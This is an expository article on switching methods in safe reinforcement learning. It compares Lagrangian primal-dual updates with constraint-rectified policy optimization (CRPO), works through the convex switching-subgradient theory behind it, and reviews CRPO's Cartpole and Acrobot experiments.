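# Switching between reward and cost gradients in safe reinforcement learning: CRPO and its successors

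## Constrained reinforcement learning and the trouble with multipliers

A switching method in safe reinforcement learning updates a policy to raise reward when the policy's estimated cost is within a fixed budget, and to lower cost when the estimate exceeds that budget. It does not use a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight that most other methods use to trade reward against cost.

In *CRPO*, Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) proposed constraint-rectified policy optimization, the best-known method of this kind, because they found multipliers slow to respond and hard to tune. Understanding their complaint requires knowing what problem both families of methods try to solve and how a multiplier behaves while a policy is still learning.

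### The constrained problem

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters θ. The standard measure of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

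J_0(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over chance in the starting state, the policy and the environment.

Safety enters as further streams of numbers. In Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, a robot earns reward by reaching a goal and incurs cost when it touches hazards along the way. Each cost has an expected discounted total J_i(π), built like J_0, and a budget d_i. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

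maximize J_0(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every cost i.

The constraint applies to expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. Limiting the cost of every episode requires a different problem formulation. For example, if the budget is 25 and we ignore discounting, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth satisfies the constraint, because its expected cost is 20.

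The best policy in a CMDP is in general random. In a one-step problem with a risky action (reward 1, cost 1), a safe action (reward 0, cost 0) and a cost budget of 0.5, the best policy picks the risky action exactly half the time. This example will come up again because multipliers handle it badly.

### Gradient steps and critics

Policy-gradient methods estimate how a total changes with the parameters θ and move θ in the direction that improves it. For reward and costs alike the gradient has the form

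∇J_i = E[ Q_i(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ] / (1 − γ).

Here Q_i(s,a) is the expected discounted total reward (for i = 0) or cost (for i ≥ 1) if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, and the average is over the states and actions that π visits. A step along ∇J_0 makes actions with high expected future reward more likely, and a step against ∇J_i for i ≥ 1 makes actions with high expected future cost less likely.

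A plain gradient step fixes how far the parameters move, but the same movement in parameters may barely touch the policy or overturn it. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each parameter. For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action (probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the parameters), the correction leaves a very simple rule:

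π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · exp( α Q_0(s,a) / (1 − γ) ) / Z(s),

where α is the step size and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. If two actions start at 0.5 each and their exponents are 1 and 0, the new probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. A step that lowers cost i uses Q_i in place of Q_0 and a minus sign in the exponent. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out, this is the classical multiplicative-weights update from online learning, and the frequency with which the policy visits each state drops out of it altogether.

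Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a common algorithm for neural-network policies, limits how far each update can move the policy. It sets a maximum Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new policies. For a small parameter change Δ, the KL divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, with the same Fisher matrix F, so the best permitted step points along the natural gradient and the limit sets its length. Xu and colleagues therefore treat TRPO as natural policy gradient with an adaptive step size. In any method that alternates between gradients, a KL-limited step to lower cost moves the policy about as far when it is barely over budget as when it is far over.

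None of these updates can use the true Q_i, which the agent does not know. It learns an estimate, called a critic, for the reward and for each cost. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the critic after every observed transition from (s,a) to (s′,a′):

Q̂_i(s,a) ← Q̂_i(s,a) + κ [ c_i + γ Q̂_i(s′,a′) − Q̂_i(s,a) ],

where κ is a learning rate and c_i is the cost just incurred (or the reward, when i = 0). The bracket compares the old estimate with one that includes a step of real experience. Averaging Q̂_i over starting states and the policy's own actions gives an estimate of J_i, the number to compare with the budget. After finitely many updates that number still contains error.

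### The Lagrangian and its delay

The usual way to handle the constraint is to fold it into the objective. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π, λ) = J_0(π) − Σ λ_i ( J_i(π) − d_i ), with every λ_i ≥ 0,

and the task becomes to maximize over π the minimum over λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ_i as a learned price of violation, which is a good way to read it: each unit of cost above budget subtracts λ_i from the objective.

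Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, make the mild assumption that some policy stays under the budget by a margin ξ > 0 (Slater's condition). The constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual then have the same optimal value, even though the problem is not convex in the policy parameters. The best multiplier is at most the difference in reward between the best policy and the strictly safe one, divided by ξ. In the two-action example, the always-safe policy earns 0.5 less reward than the best policy and has a margin of 0.5, so the bound is 1, which is also the value of the best multiplier.

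A primal-dual method searches for policy and price together, in turn:

θ ← θ + α ( ∇J_0 − Σ λ_i ∇J_i )

λ_i ← max( 0, λ_i + β ( J_i − d_i ) )

The second line raises the multiplier λ while the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it while the cost is below the budget, at a speed set by the dual step size β. Many implementations also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ to keep its size steady, as in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020).

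Suppose a multiplier has risen to 2 while the policy was over budget, the dual step size is 0.01, and the policy's cost has since fallen to 5 under budget and stays there. Each update lowers the multiplier by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so it needs 40 updates to reach zero. Throughout those updates, the gradient pushes the policy to cut a cost that is already within budget. With the division by 1 + λ, the cost gradient has two thirds of the total weight at the start and still has half after 20 updates. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used training batches of 20,000 environment steps. At one multiplier update per batch, 40 updates would take 800,000 steps.

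Xu and colleagues make this delay their main argument for switching. The delay is a real drawback, but they slightly overstate it. If the budget binds at the optimum, the multiplier should settle at a positive value where the two gradients balance, not fall to zero. With a best multiplier of 1.5, only the first 10 of the 40 updates put too much weight on cost. If that extra weight drives cost further under budget, the multiplier also falls faster than 0.05 per update.

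The same lag is dangerous when the multiplier needs to rise. From zero, with cost 5 over budget, the multiplier needs 20 updates to reach 1, and the policy can keep violating the constraint in the meantime. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) says Lagrangian methods often break constraints during training because the objective favours a safe solution but the current value of λ may not. The convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues review make this worse, since they rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy.

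Stooke and colleagues explain the resulting motion using control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which makes its update an integral controller. The sum grows while cost is above budget, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget. Because the penalty is then at its largest, cost drops well below the budget, the sum shrinks, and cost climbs again. In their plots, cost and multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. They saw oscillation, or overshoot with slow settling, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

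### Choosing the dual step size

A larger β shortens the delay but can reduce reward. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues raised the dual step size over several orders of magnitude. The cost oscillations shrank and eventually vanished, but reward also fell. On a second task with the same robot, the weight λ/(1+λ) that the update places on cost jumped between its extremes, which they took to be the likely cause of the lost reward. At those extremes the update is nearly a pure reward gradient or a pure cost gradient, so a multiplier with a very large step size acts somewhat like a crude switch. The resemblance is loose, since the multiplier still sums past violations, but it is a reason not to assume that fast alternation between the gradients leaves reward intact.

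The right step size also differs between tasks. Xu and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 upwards for their primal-dual baseline on two small control problems, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm). The best value for Cartpole was 0.005, ten times the best value for Acrobot, 0.0005. Smaller values enforced the constraints too slowly, and larger ones made the policy overly conservative. Xu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, though nothing in Stooke and colleagues' results contradicts their findings.

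Part of the sensitivity comes from the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the best multiplier ten times larger, so the dual step size must also grow tenfold for learning to proceed as before. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Learning curves were then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

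To reduce the oscillations, they added two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to rising cost before it reaches the limit. The resulting PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller damped the oscillations and kept reward high over a wide range of dual step sizes.

Spoor and colleagues later compared the plain update, a PID update and the best fixed multiplier on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, with ten runs per setting, and found that none was best on every task. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the plain update ended at an average cost of 9.06 and the PID update at 27.47. On a task with a running four-legged robot and a limit of 25, the plain update ended at 27.75 and the PID update at 18.60. They tested only one setting of the PID gains, a common default with the derivative term off, so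 the results are stronger evidence against that setting than against PID updates in general.

Work on the problem continues. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for every state and calls instability a widely recognized difficulty even with a single multiplier. Practitioners still use multipliers, with some justification. They take a few lines of code to add to any standard algorithm, and in an early Safety Gym comparison that Stooke and colleagues cite, simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed the more elaborate constrained policy optimization.

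### Three claims about safety

"The method satisfies the constraint" can mean three different things.

The weakest useful guarantee is that *the returned policy is near budget*. The algorithm picks this policy by a stated rule, often a random draw from the policies it passed through. Ding and colleagues prove a bound of this sort on the violation averaged over all iterations. Overspending and underspending cancel in this average, so a run that alternates between 10 over budget and 10 under has an average violation of zero, even though half its policies break the constraint. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that using the result as stated means storing every policy and drawing one at random, and that the one drawn may violate the budget badly. CRPO's guarantee also concerns a random draw, though from a narrower set.

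In practice people keep the final network, so the last policy needs to be near budget. The two-action example shows why a multiplier alone does not ensure this. With a multiplier below 1, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian always takes the risky action; above 1, it never does; at exactly 1, every mixture ties. The policy can therefore keep swinging between the two actions while its average settles at the correct mixture, which takes the risky action half the time. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the natural-gradient primal-dual method ended on a policy that violated its constraint, while two modified versions ended within it. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the objective, which breaks the tie, so that in the example the best policy at a multiplier of 1 is exactly half and half. They prove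 guarantees for the last policy of a primal-dual method. The problem therefore comes from the plain update rather than from multipliers as such.

The strongest claim is that *every policy during training is near budget*. Stooke and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which J_C(π_m) ≤ d must hold at every iterate m up to the current one, and they score methods by the sum of violations over training. A robot that learns on its own hardware needs this property because it physically runs each bad policy, whereas a controller trained in simulation can do without it. If every policy is near budget, then so are the last policy and any policy drawn at random from the run, but a last policy near budget doesn't imply that a random draw will be, or the reverse.

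All three concern expected cost, and published figures usually average over runs as well, which can hide a failure of any of the three. On a running task with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues report that the PID update had an average final cost of 16.76, well within the limit, but a standard deviation of 28.28 across ten runs. Costs cannot be negative, so a standard deviation that large means at least one run ended above 25.

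## Switching methods in convex optimization before 2020

Switching between two gradients is older than safe reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues say CRPO was inspired by cooperative stochastic approximation, a convex optimization method that adapts an algorithm from the 1960s. The proof that switching works in the convex setting takes a few lines of algebra.

The problem is to minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where x is a vector in a simple convex set X, such as a box or a ball. Both functions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph. To compare this with a CMDP, read f as negative reward and g as expected cost minus budget. With a step size α and a tolerance η, the rule at each point x_t is

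if g(x_t) ≤ η: x_{t+1} = P( x_t − α f′(x_t) ) (an objective step)

otherwise: x_{t+1} = P( x_t − α g′(x_t) ) (a constraint step)

where P moves a point that has left X back to the nearest point of X. The symbols f′ and g′ stand for gradients or, where a function has a kink, subgradients: the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph at that point and stays below it elsewhere. The method never has to project onto the region where g ≤ 0, which can have a complicated shape.

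Boris Polyak usually gets the credit for this rule, and he seems to deserve it. His survey of Soviet research, printed in *Nonsmooth Optimization* (Lemarechal and Mifflin, 1978), credits his paper *A general method for solving extremal problems* (1967) with extending subgradient methods to constrained problems. Naum Shor had developed the unconstrained method in 1962 for large transportation problems. According to the survey, the 1967 paper proved convergence for step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. The survey gives no rate for the constrained method. A Russian-language review, *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023), also attributes switching to him, and attributes the continuing interest in it to how little memory each iteration needs.

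### The convex proof

Let x* be the best feasible point and f* its objective value. Let D be the distance from the starting point to x*, and let G be an upper bound on the length of every gradient. The proof follows the squared distance to x*. If h_t is the gradient used at step t, then

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − 2α⟨h_t, x_t − x*⟩ + α²G².

The projection P cannot spoil this inequality, since x* lies in X and moving to the nearest point of X never increases the distance to it. Convexity then takes care of the middle term. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

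on an objective step, ⟨f′(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ ≥ f(x_t) − f*;

on a constraint step, ⟨g′(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ ≥ g(x_t) − g(x*) > η.

The last inequality holds because the method takes a constraint step only when g(x_t) > η, while g(x*) ≤ 0. Adding up T steps, dropping the final squared distance (which is not negative) and dividing by two gives

α Σ ( f(x_t) − f* ) + αη · (number of constraint steps) ≤ D²/2 + α²G²T/2,

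where the sum runs over objective steps only.

*Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (Lan and Zhou, 2016) considers two cases of an inequality of this form. If the sum on the left is zero or negative, the average objective over the objective steps is no worse than the optimum. Otherwise, the contribution of the constraint steps alone cannot exceed the right-hand side, so for a large enough η, at least half of all steps are objective steps.

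With D = G = 1, T = 10,000, α = 0.01 and η = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and each constraint step adds at least 0.0002 to the left. In the second case, the method therefore takes at most 5,000 constraint steps and at least 5,000 objective steps. The gaps f(x_t) − f* over the objective steps add up to at most 1/0.01 = 100, so the average gap is at most 0.02. The average violation is also at most 0.02, because the method takes objective steps only from points where g ≤ 0.02. At least one step must be an objective step, because 10,000 constraint steps would contribute at least 2 to a sum that cannot exceed 1.

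This argument drops the constraint-step term. If we keep it, a run with n objective steps has an average gap of at most 0.02 − 100/n, which is never more than 0.01. Bayandina, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2017), in *Mirror Descent and Convex Optimization Problems With Non-Smooth Inequality Constraints*, keep the term, so their proof needs no either/or step. With Euclidean distance, their bound makes both errors at most ε after about D²G²/ε² steps. The same 10,000 steps would therefore have allowed a tolerance of 0.01, and halving the error again takes four times as many. Their algorithm also sets each step size from the gradient it has just computed, so the user doesn't need to know G in advance.

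A one-dimensional example shows what these guarantees allow. The problem is to minimize −x on the interval from −1 to 1, subject to x/2 ≤ 0. The optimum is x = 0, with f* = 0. Starting at −1 with the settings above, the method takes 105 objective steps and reaches x = 0.05. It then repeats two constraint steps of length 0.005 and one objective step of length 0.01. After 10,000 steps it has taken 3,403 objective steps, well under half, so the first case applies. The average objective over those steps is −0.024, which is below f* only because the points violate the constraint by 0.012 on average. At the last point, g = 0.0225, slightly above the tolerance.

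The theorem covers the average of the points from which the method took objective steps, not the last point. It holds for the average because a convex function's value at an average of points is never more than the average of its values at those points. According to Lan and Zhou, Polyak's original method instead returned the best of the points from which it took objective steps.

### Constraints known only through samples

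Lan and Zhou made the rule work when g is an expectation that the algorithm can only sample. One of their examples is choosing a portfolio under a limit on conditional value at risk, roughly the average loss in the worst cases. Earlier stochastic approximation methods had to project onto the feasible set at every iteration, which is impractical when evaluating g even once requires computing an expectation. *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently* (2021) describes Lan and Zhou's algorithm as a first attempt to solve such problems with stochastic approximation.

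Cooperative stochastic approximation (CSA) replaces g(x_t) in the test with an unbiased estimate, such as the average of J random samples, and both gradients with sampled ones. It returns a weighted average of the points that passed the test. For convex problems, Lan and Zhou prove that it needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to bring both the objective gap and the violation down to ε. If both functions are strongly convex, meaning they curve upward at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, this improves to the order of 1/ε. They say this rate was new even for problems without noise.

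Their results also bound the extra violation caused by noise in the test. When the noise has light tails and scale σ, the violation exceeds the tolerance by more than zσ/√J with probability at most n·exp(−z²/3), where n is the number of points that passed the test. Suppose that up to 10,000 points pass, σ = 1, and we want an excess of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence. Then z must be about 6, so each test needs J ≈ 90,000 samples. The bound is pessimistic because it covers all those points at once. Still, a tolerance of 0.02 is of little use if the estimate of g is typically wrong by 0.1.

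CSA handles only one constraint, which Xu and colleagues list as a difference from CRPO. This matters little when the constraints are known exactly. Bayandina and colleagues point out that several constraints g_i(x) ≤ 0 are equivalent to the single constraint max g_i(x) ≤ 0, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The limitation is more serious when the constraints are estimated with noise, because the largest of several unbiased estimates tends to overstate the largest true value. However, an algorithm does not have to find the worst constraint. *Mirror Descent Methods for Quasar Convex Optimization Problems With Non-Smooth Inequality Constraints* (2026) modifies the constraint step to avoid evaluating every constraint, which saves time when there are many. CRPO also lets the user pick any violated constraint.

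### Recovering the multiplier

Switching never computes a multiplier, but in a convex problem the record of steps contains one. Bayandina and colleagues estimate the multiplier of constraint i by

λ̂_i = (sum of step sizes on constraint i) / (sum of step sizes on the objective).

With a constant step size, this is the number of constraint steps divided by the number of objective steps. The one-dimensional run gives 6,597/3,403 ≈ 1.94. The exact multiplier is 2, the value of λ at which the slope of −x + λx/2 is zero. The difference of 0.06 comes from the first 105 steps, before the run reached the constraint.

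The ratio λ̂ approximates the multiplier because the steps must nearly cancel. If we ignore projections onto X, the total movement is −α times the sum of all the gradients used. The points stay in a bounded region, so over a long run that sum is small compared with the number of steps. Dividing the sum by the number of objective steps shows that the average objective gradient plus λ̂ times the average constraint gradient is close to zero. The multiplier is defined by the corresponding condition that the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero.

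Let φ(λ) be the lowest value of the Lagrangian f + Σ λ_i g_i over X. For any nonnegative multipliers λ, φ(λ) is a lower bound on the objective at every feasible point. Bayandina and colleagues prove that when X is bounded, the averaged point x̄ and the recovered multipliers λ̂ satisfy f(x̄) − φ(λ̂) ≤ ε, in the same number of steps as before. A user can therefore compute λ̂ after a run and, if φ is easy to evaluate, bound how far f(x̄) can exceed the optimal value.

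In *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes*, Nesterov (2023) uses the same ratio for two other switching schemes and presents it as a simpler alternative to augmented Lagrangian methods. The schemes differ in the length of the constraint step. In the first, the step goes just far enough for the tangent to g to reach zero. A convex function lies above its tangent, so the new point generally still violates the constraint. To counter this, the second scheme applies the same step-length rule to both kinds of step.

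He also gives a problem that has no best multiplier, which is to minimize x₂ over the unit disc subject to x₁ ≥ 1. The only feasible point is (1, 0), where the constraint holds with equality, so Slater's condition fails. Here φ(λ) = λ − √(1 + λ²), which approaches the optimal value 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. With a tolerance of 0.02, the constraint becomes x₁ ≥ 0.98 and the objective can fall to about −0.2, which is below the optimal value by ten times the tolerance. Even when a best multiplier exists, Nesterov's error bound for φ(λ̂) grows with the size of that multiplier.

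These results qualify the claim that switching methods avoid multipliers. The user does not have to choose an initial multiplier value or a dual step size, but the relative frequency of the two kinds of step still determines the balance between the two gradients.

### Without convexity

The proof uses convexity both to bound the inner products with tangents and to pass from a set of points to their average. Neither step is valid in policy optimization, even in the one-step problem with a risky and a safe action. Let the policy choose the risky action with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that its expected cost is also σ(θ), with a budget of 0.5. The best policy has θ = 0. At θ = 5 the cost is 0.993, which is 0.493 over budget, but its slope is only 0.0066, so the inner product in the proof is 0.0066 × 5 ≈ 0.033. Convexity would require at least 0.493, so a constraint step from this point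 makes about a fifteenth of the progress that the proof requires.

Longer problems add another source of nonconvexity, because the probability of reaching a later state is a product of earlier action probabilities. Averaging also fails, because averaging two networks' parameters can produce a policy that behaves like neither. CRPO returns a randomly drawn policy, which needs no averaging inequality, and Xu and colleagues prove its guarantee with a different argument.

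Part of the convex theory still applies in reinforcement learning. Bayandina and colleagues state their results for mirror descent, a family of methods that replaces squared distance with other measures of separation. For probability distributions, mirror descent with entropy gives the same multiplicative-weights update as the natural policy gradient for softmax policies.

Other researchers have relaxed the convexity assumption. Quasar-convexity, the condition in the 2026 mirror descent paper, requires the tangent inequality to hold only in the direction of a minimizer and only up to a constant factor. In the example above, that factor would have to be below 0.07 at θ = 5. This limit shrinks toward zero as θ grows, so no fixed factor works for all policies.

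Another relaxation is weak convexity, which requires only that adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes the function convex. This permits dips and humps of limited curvature. *Quadratically Regularized Subgradient Methods for Weakly Convex Optimization with Weakly Convex Constraints* (2019) handles such problems with two nested loops. The outer loop makes the objective and constraint strongly convex by adding to each a quadratic penalty on distance from the current point. The inner loop approximately solves the resulting subproblem by switching, and its solution becomes the next point. The method takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps in total, compared with 1/ε² for convex problems. At ε = 0.02 that is 2,500 times as many, ignoring constants. The guarantee is also weaker because ε now measures closeness to a stationary point, where no small permitted move improves the objective to first order,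 though a much better solution may exist elsewhere.

*First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses the same nested design and extends it to problems with no strictly feasible point. The paper notes that another solver for the convex subproblems could replace switching, given adequate theory. In both papers, the proofs for switching cover only the convex subproblems, and the outer loop handles the nonconvexity. CRPO has no outer loop and applies the switching rule directly to the nonconvex problem.

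## Constraint-rectified policy optimization, 2020–2021: the rule and its first tests

Xu, Liang and Lan first described CRPO in November 2020, in *A Primal Approach to Constrained Policy Optimization*. Lan had already co-written the paper on cooperative stochastic approximation. "Primal" means that the algorithm updates only the policy and keeps no multipliers. The 2020 abstract presents the convergence analysis as the first of its kind for safe reinforcement learning algorithms. For the 2021 conference version, Xu and colleagues changed the title to *CRPO* and limited the abstract's claim to primal algorithms.

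### The rule

The user sets the budgets d_i, the tolerance η, the number of iterations T and a step size for the policy. Training can start from any policy, with an empty set N0. At iteration t, with current policy π_t, the algorithm does the following:

1. It trains a critic Q̂_0 for the reward and a critic Q̂_i for each cost, keeping π_t fixed.
2. It estimates each expected total cost as Ĵ_i = Σ_j ρ_j Q̂_i(s_j, a_j), a weighted average of the critic's values over a batch of starting states and actions.
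3. If Ĵ_i ≤ d_i + η for every cost i, it adds π_t to N0 and takes one reward step.
4. Otherwise, it picks any cost with Ĵ_i > d_i + η and takes one cost step on it.

After T iterations, it returns a policy drawn uniformly at random from N0.

In a problem with few states and actions, the batch can contain every state-action pair. The weight ρ_j is then the probability that an episode starts in s_j and the policy picks a_j there. With a neural network and many states, the algorithm samples starting states, samples an action from the policy in each, and takes a plain average of the critic's values. Neither estimate needs experience beyond what the agent gathers to train the critics, because the critic's value for the first action already includes everything expected to follow.

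Suppose an episode is a single decision between two actions with costs of 20 and 40, and the policy picks the lower-cost action with probability 0.7. The estimated cost is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 0.5, CRPO takes a cost step because 26 exceeds 25.5. Using the natural-gradient rule for softmax policies with α/(1 − γ) = 0.02, it multiplies the probabilities by e^(−0.4) and e^(−0.8) and rescales them to about 0.78 and 0.22. The expected cost falls to about 24.5, so the next update is a reward step.

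The rewards of the two actions did not affect that cost step, so the probabilities would have changed by the same amount whether the higher-cost action earned a reward of 1 or 1,000. A Lagrangian update would have balanced the lost reward against the reduction in cost, weighted by the current multiplier. CRPO balances reward and cost only over many iterations, through the mix of reward steps and cost steps.

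In a reward step, CRPO first adds the policy that passed the test to N0, then updates it. The updated policy may be well over budget, and it enters N0 only if it passes its own test at the next iteration.

### Four iterations with two costs

With budgets of 25 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.5, cost steps begin above 25.5 for cost 1 and above 10.5 for cost 2. Four iterations might go like this:

| Iteration | Estimates (cost 1, cost 2) | Test | Update | N0 afterwards |
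|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 8 | both pass | reward step | π_1 |
| 2 | 27, 9 | cost 1 fails | cost step on cost 1 | π_1 |
| 3 | 25.4, 9.5 | both pass | reward step | π_1, π_3 |
| 4 | 26, 11 | both fail | cost step on either cost | π_1, π_3 |

At iteration 3, the policy exceeds its budget for cost 1 by 0.4, but CRPO still takes a reward step and keeps the policy as a possible output. If training stopped after iteration 4, the algorithm would return π_1 or π_3 with equal probability. Their estimated costs average 22.7 and 8.75, both within budget, even though π_3 exceeds the budget for cost 1.

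Between iterations 2 and 3, cost 1 fell from 27 to 25.4, but cost 2 rose from 9 to 9.5. This can happen because a cost step uses the gradient of only one cost. If lowering one cost tends to raise another, the algorithm may need several steps on different costs before it can return to increasing the reward.

At iteration 4 both estimates are 1 over budget, which is 4% of one budget and 10% of the other. The rule does not prioritize the larger relative violation. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the violated constraints, while the algorithm in their paper permits any choice. The tolerance is also a single number for all costs, so here it equals 2% of one budget and 5% of the other. A user who wants the same relative slack for both would have to rescale the costs first.

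If no policy passes the test, N0 stays empty and the algorithm has nothing to return. The convergence theorems show that, with high probability, this does not happen when the tolerance and step size are set suitably.

### The choice of optimizer

Each update in CRPO is an unconstrained policy update, so any policy optimizer can perform it. In a cost step, the optimizer maximizes the negative of a cost instead of the reward. Xu and colleagues use the natural policy gradient in their proofs and TRPO in their experiments. They also list proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits each update by clipping changes in the action probabilities, and soft actor-critic, which can learn from experience gathered by earlier policies.

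This makes CRPO easy to add to existing code, but many optimizers use momentum, which can weaken the switch by replacing the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. With the common coefficient of 0.9, the first cost step after a long run of reward steps would still be nine tenths reward gradient. If the gradients have similar lengths, the cost gradient would outweigh the reward gradient only from the seventh cost step. Xu and colleagues propose adding momentum to CRPO as future work, to speed up convergence. Keeping a separate running average for the reward and for each cost would avoid the carry-over but would need some extra memory.

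### The case against primal-dual methods

The main advantage that Xu and colleagues claim for CRPO over primal-dual methods is that it responds immediately to constraint violations. CRPO keeps no running sum of violations, so the update changes direction in the same iteration in which an estimate crosses the threshold, whereas a multiplier can take dozens of updates to adjust. This difference follows from the update rules. How soon the cost actually falls is an empirical question, which the experiments address, because it depends on the step size and on whether the critic's estimates reflect the violation.

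By construction, CRPO also has no dual step size or initial multiplier. It adds a tolerance, which a plain primal-dual method doesn't have, so removing the dual step size reduces tuning only if the tolerance is easier to set. Xu and colleagues tested how sensitive their baseline is to the dual step size. They rely on earlier papers for sensitivity to the initial multiplier, which they set to zero for their own baseline in both tasks.

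Xu and colleagues also argue that CRPO can start from a policy that violates the constraints. This distinguishes it from constrained policy optimization (CPO) more than from primal-dual methods. At each iteration, CPO linearizes the constrained problem around the current policy and solves for the next one. They say it needs a feasible starting policy to work well, and that such a policy can be very hard to find when there are several constraints. Primal-dual methods don't have this requirement, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have always reached the feasible region eventually.

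The CRPO experiments left out CPO for this reason, so they did not compare CRPO with the method this argument targets. The omission is debatable because CPO has a recovery step for infeasible policies that lowers only the cost, much like a cost step in CRPO, though CPO's usual implementation handles only one constraint.

The slides also list slow convergence as a drawback of primal-dual methods, but they report the same proven convergence rate for CRPO as for a primal-dual method from 2020. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect CRPO to be faster, and evidence of any speed advantage has to come from the experiments.

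### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. In Cartpole, balancing the pole on the cart earns a reward of 1 per step for at most 200 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent applies a torque at the joint of the two-link arm for 500 steps and earns 1 whenever the tip is at a height of 0.5. Each task has two costs:

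| Task | The agent pays 1 for each step in which | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | the cart is in one of five marked bands of the track | 40 |
| Cartpole | the pole tilts more than 6 degrees | 10 |
| Acrobot | it applies torque +1 while the first link swings anticlockwise | 50 |
| Acrobot | it applies torque +1 while the second link swings anticlockwise relative to the first | 50 |

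The track in Cartpole runs from −2.4 to 2.4, and each band is 0.2 wide. One band covers the centre, where the cart starts, so an agent that balances the pole on the spot could incur the band cost at all 200 steps, five times the limit. To stay within the limits, the agent has to move the cart aside without tilting the pole far, then balance the pole there.

CRPO and the baseline, a primal-dual method called PDO, both used TRPO updates and a softmax policy network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Xu and colleagues averaged the results over 10 random seeds. They also trained TRPO without constraints to show how much reward the agent could get if it ignored the costs.

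The CRPO paper tuned PDO's dual step size separately for each task. It lists six candidate values, but 0.005 appears twice, so the last entry may be a misprint for 0.05. Because of this tuning, a badly chosen dual step size is unlikely to explain PDO's results.

Unconstrained TRPO earned the most reward but broke the limits. CRPO earned more than PDO, and its costs followed the limits almost exactly. PDO's final policy also satisfied the constraints, but during training PDO enforced them too strongly or too weakly, and its costs were less stable. According to the slides, which show curves over 1,000 episodes, CRPO's costs dropped below the limits much sooner than PDO's, which is the experimental support for the claim that CRPO responds faster. A baseline multiplier that starts at zero will react late to the first violations, so that starting value may explain some of the gap.

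Acrobot tests recovery from an infeasible start better than Cartpole does. An untrained agent in Cartpole typically drops the pole after about 20 steps, so its average band cost cannot reach the limit of 40. The limit starts to matter only once the agent has learned to balance the pole. In Acrobot, an untrained agent picks each of the three torques about a third of the time, and each link swings anticlockwise about half the time, so each cost comes to roughly 500 × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 83, well above the limit of 50. CRPO's success on Acrobot therefore supports the claim that it can recover from an infeasible start.

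Because CRPO's costs stay close to their limits, Xu and colleagues infer that it explores the boundary of the feasible region, and they credit this for its high reward. That inference is doubtful for Cartpole. The cart needs to travel only a little over 0.1 to leave the central band, and the next band begins at 1.1. An agent that moves the cart between the bands within 40 steps and balances the pole there can earn the full reward of 200 with both costs under their limits, so a policy exactly at the limits could not earn more. The reward curves show that CRPO did better than PDO, but staying close to the cost limits is not evidence that its policy was near the best possible.

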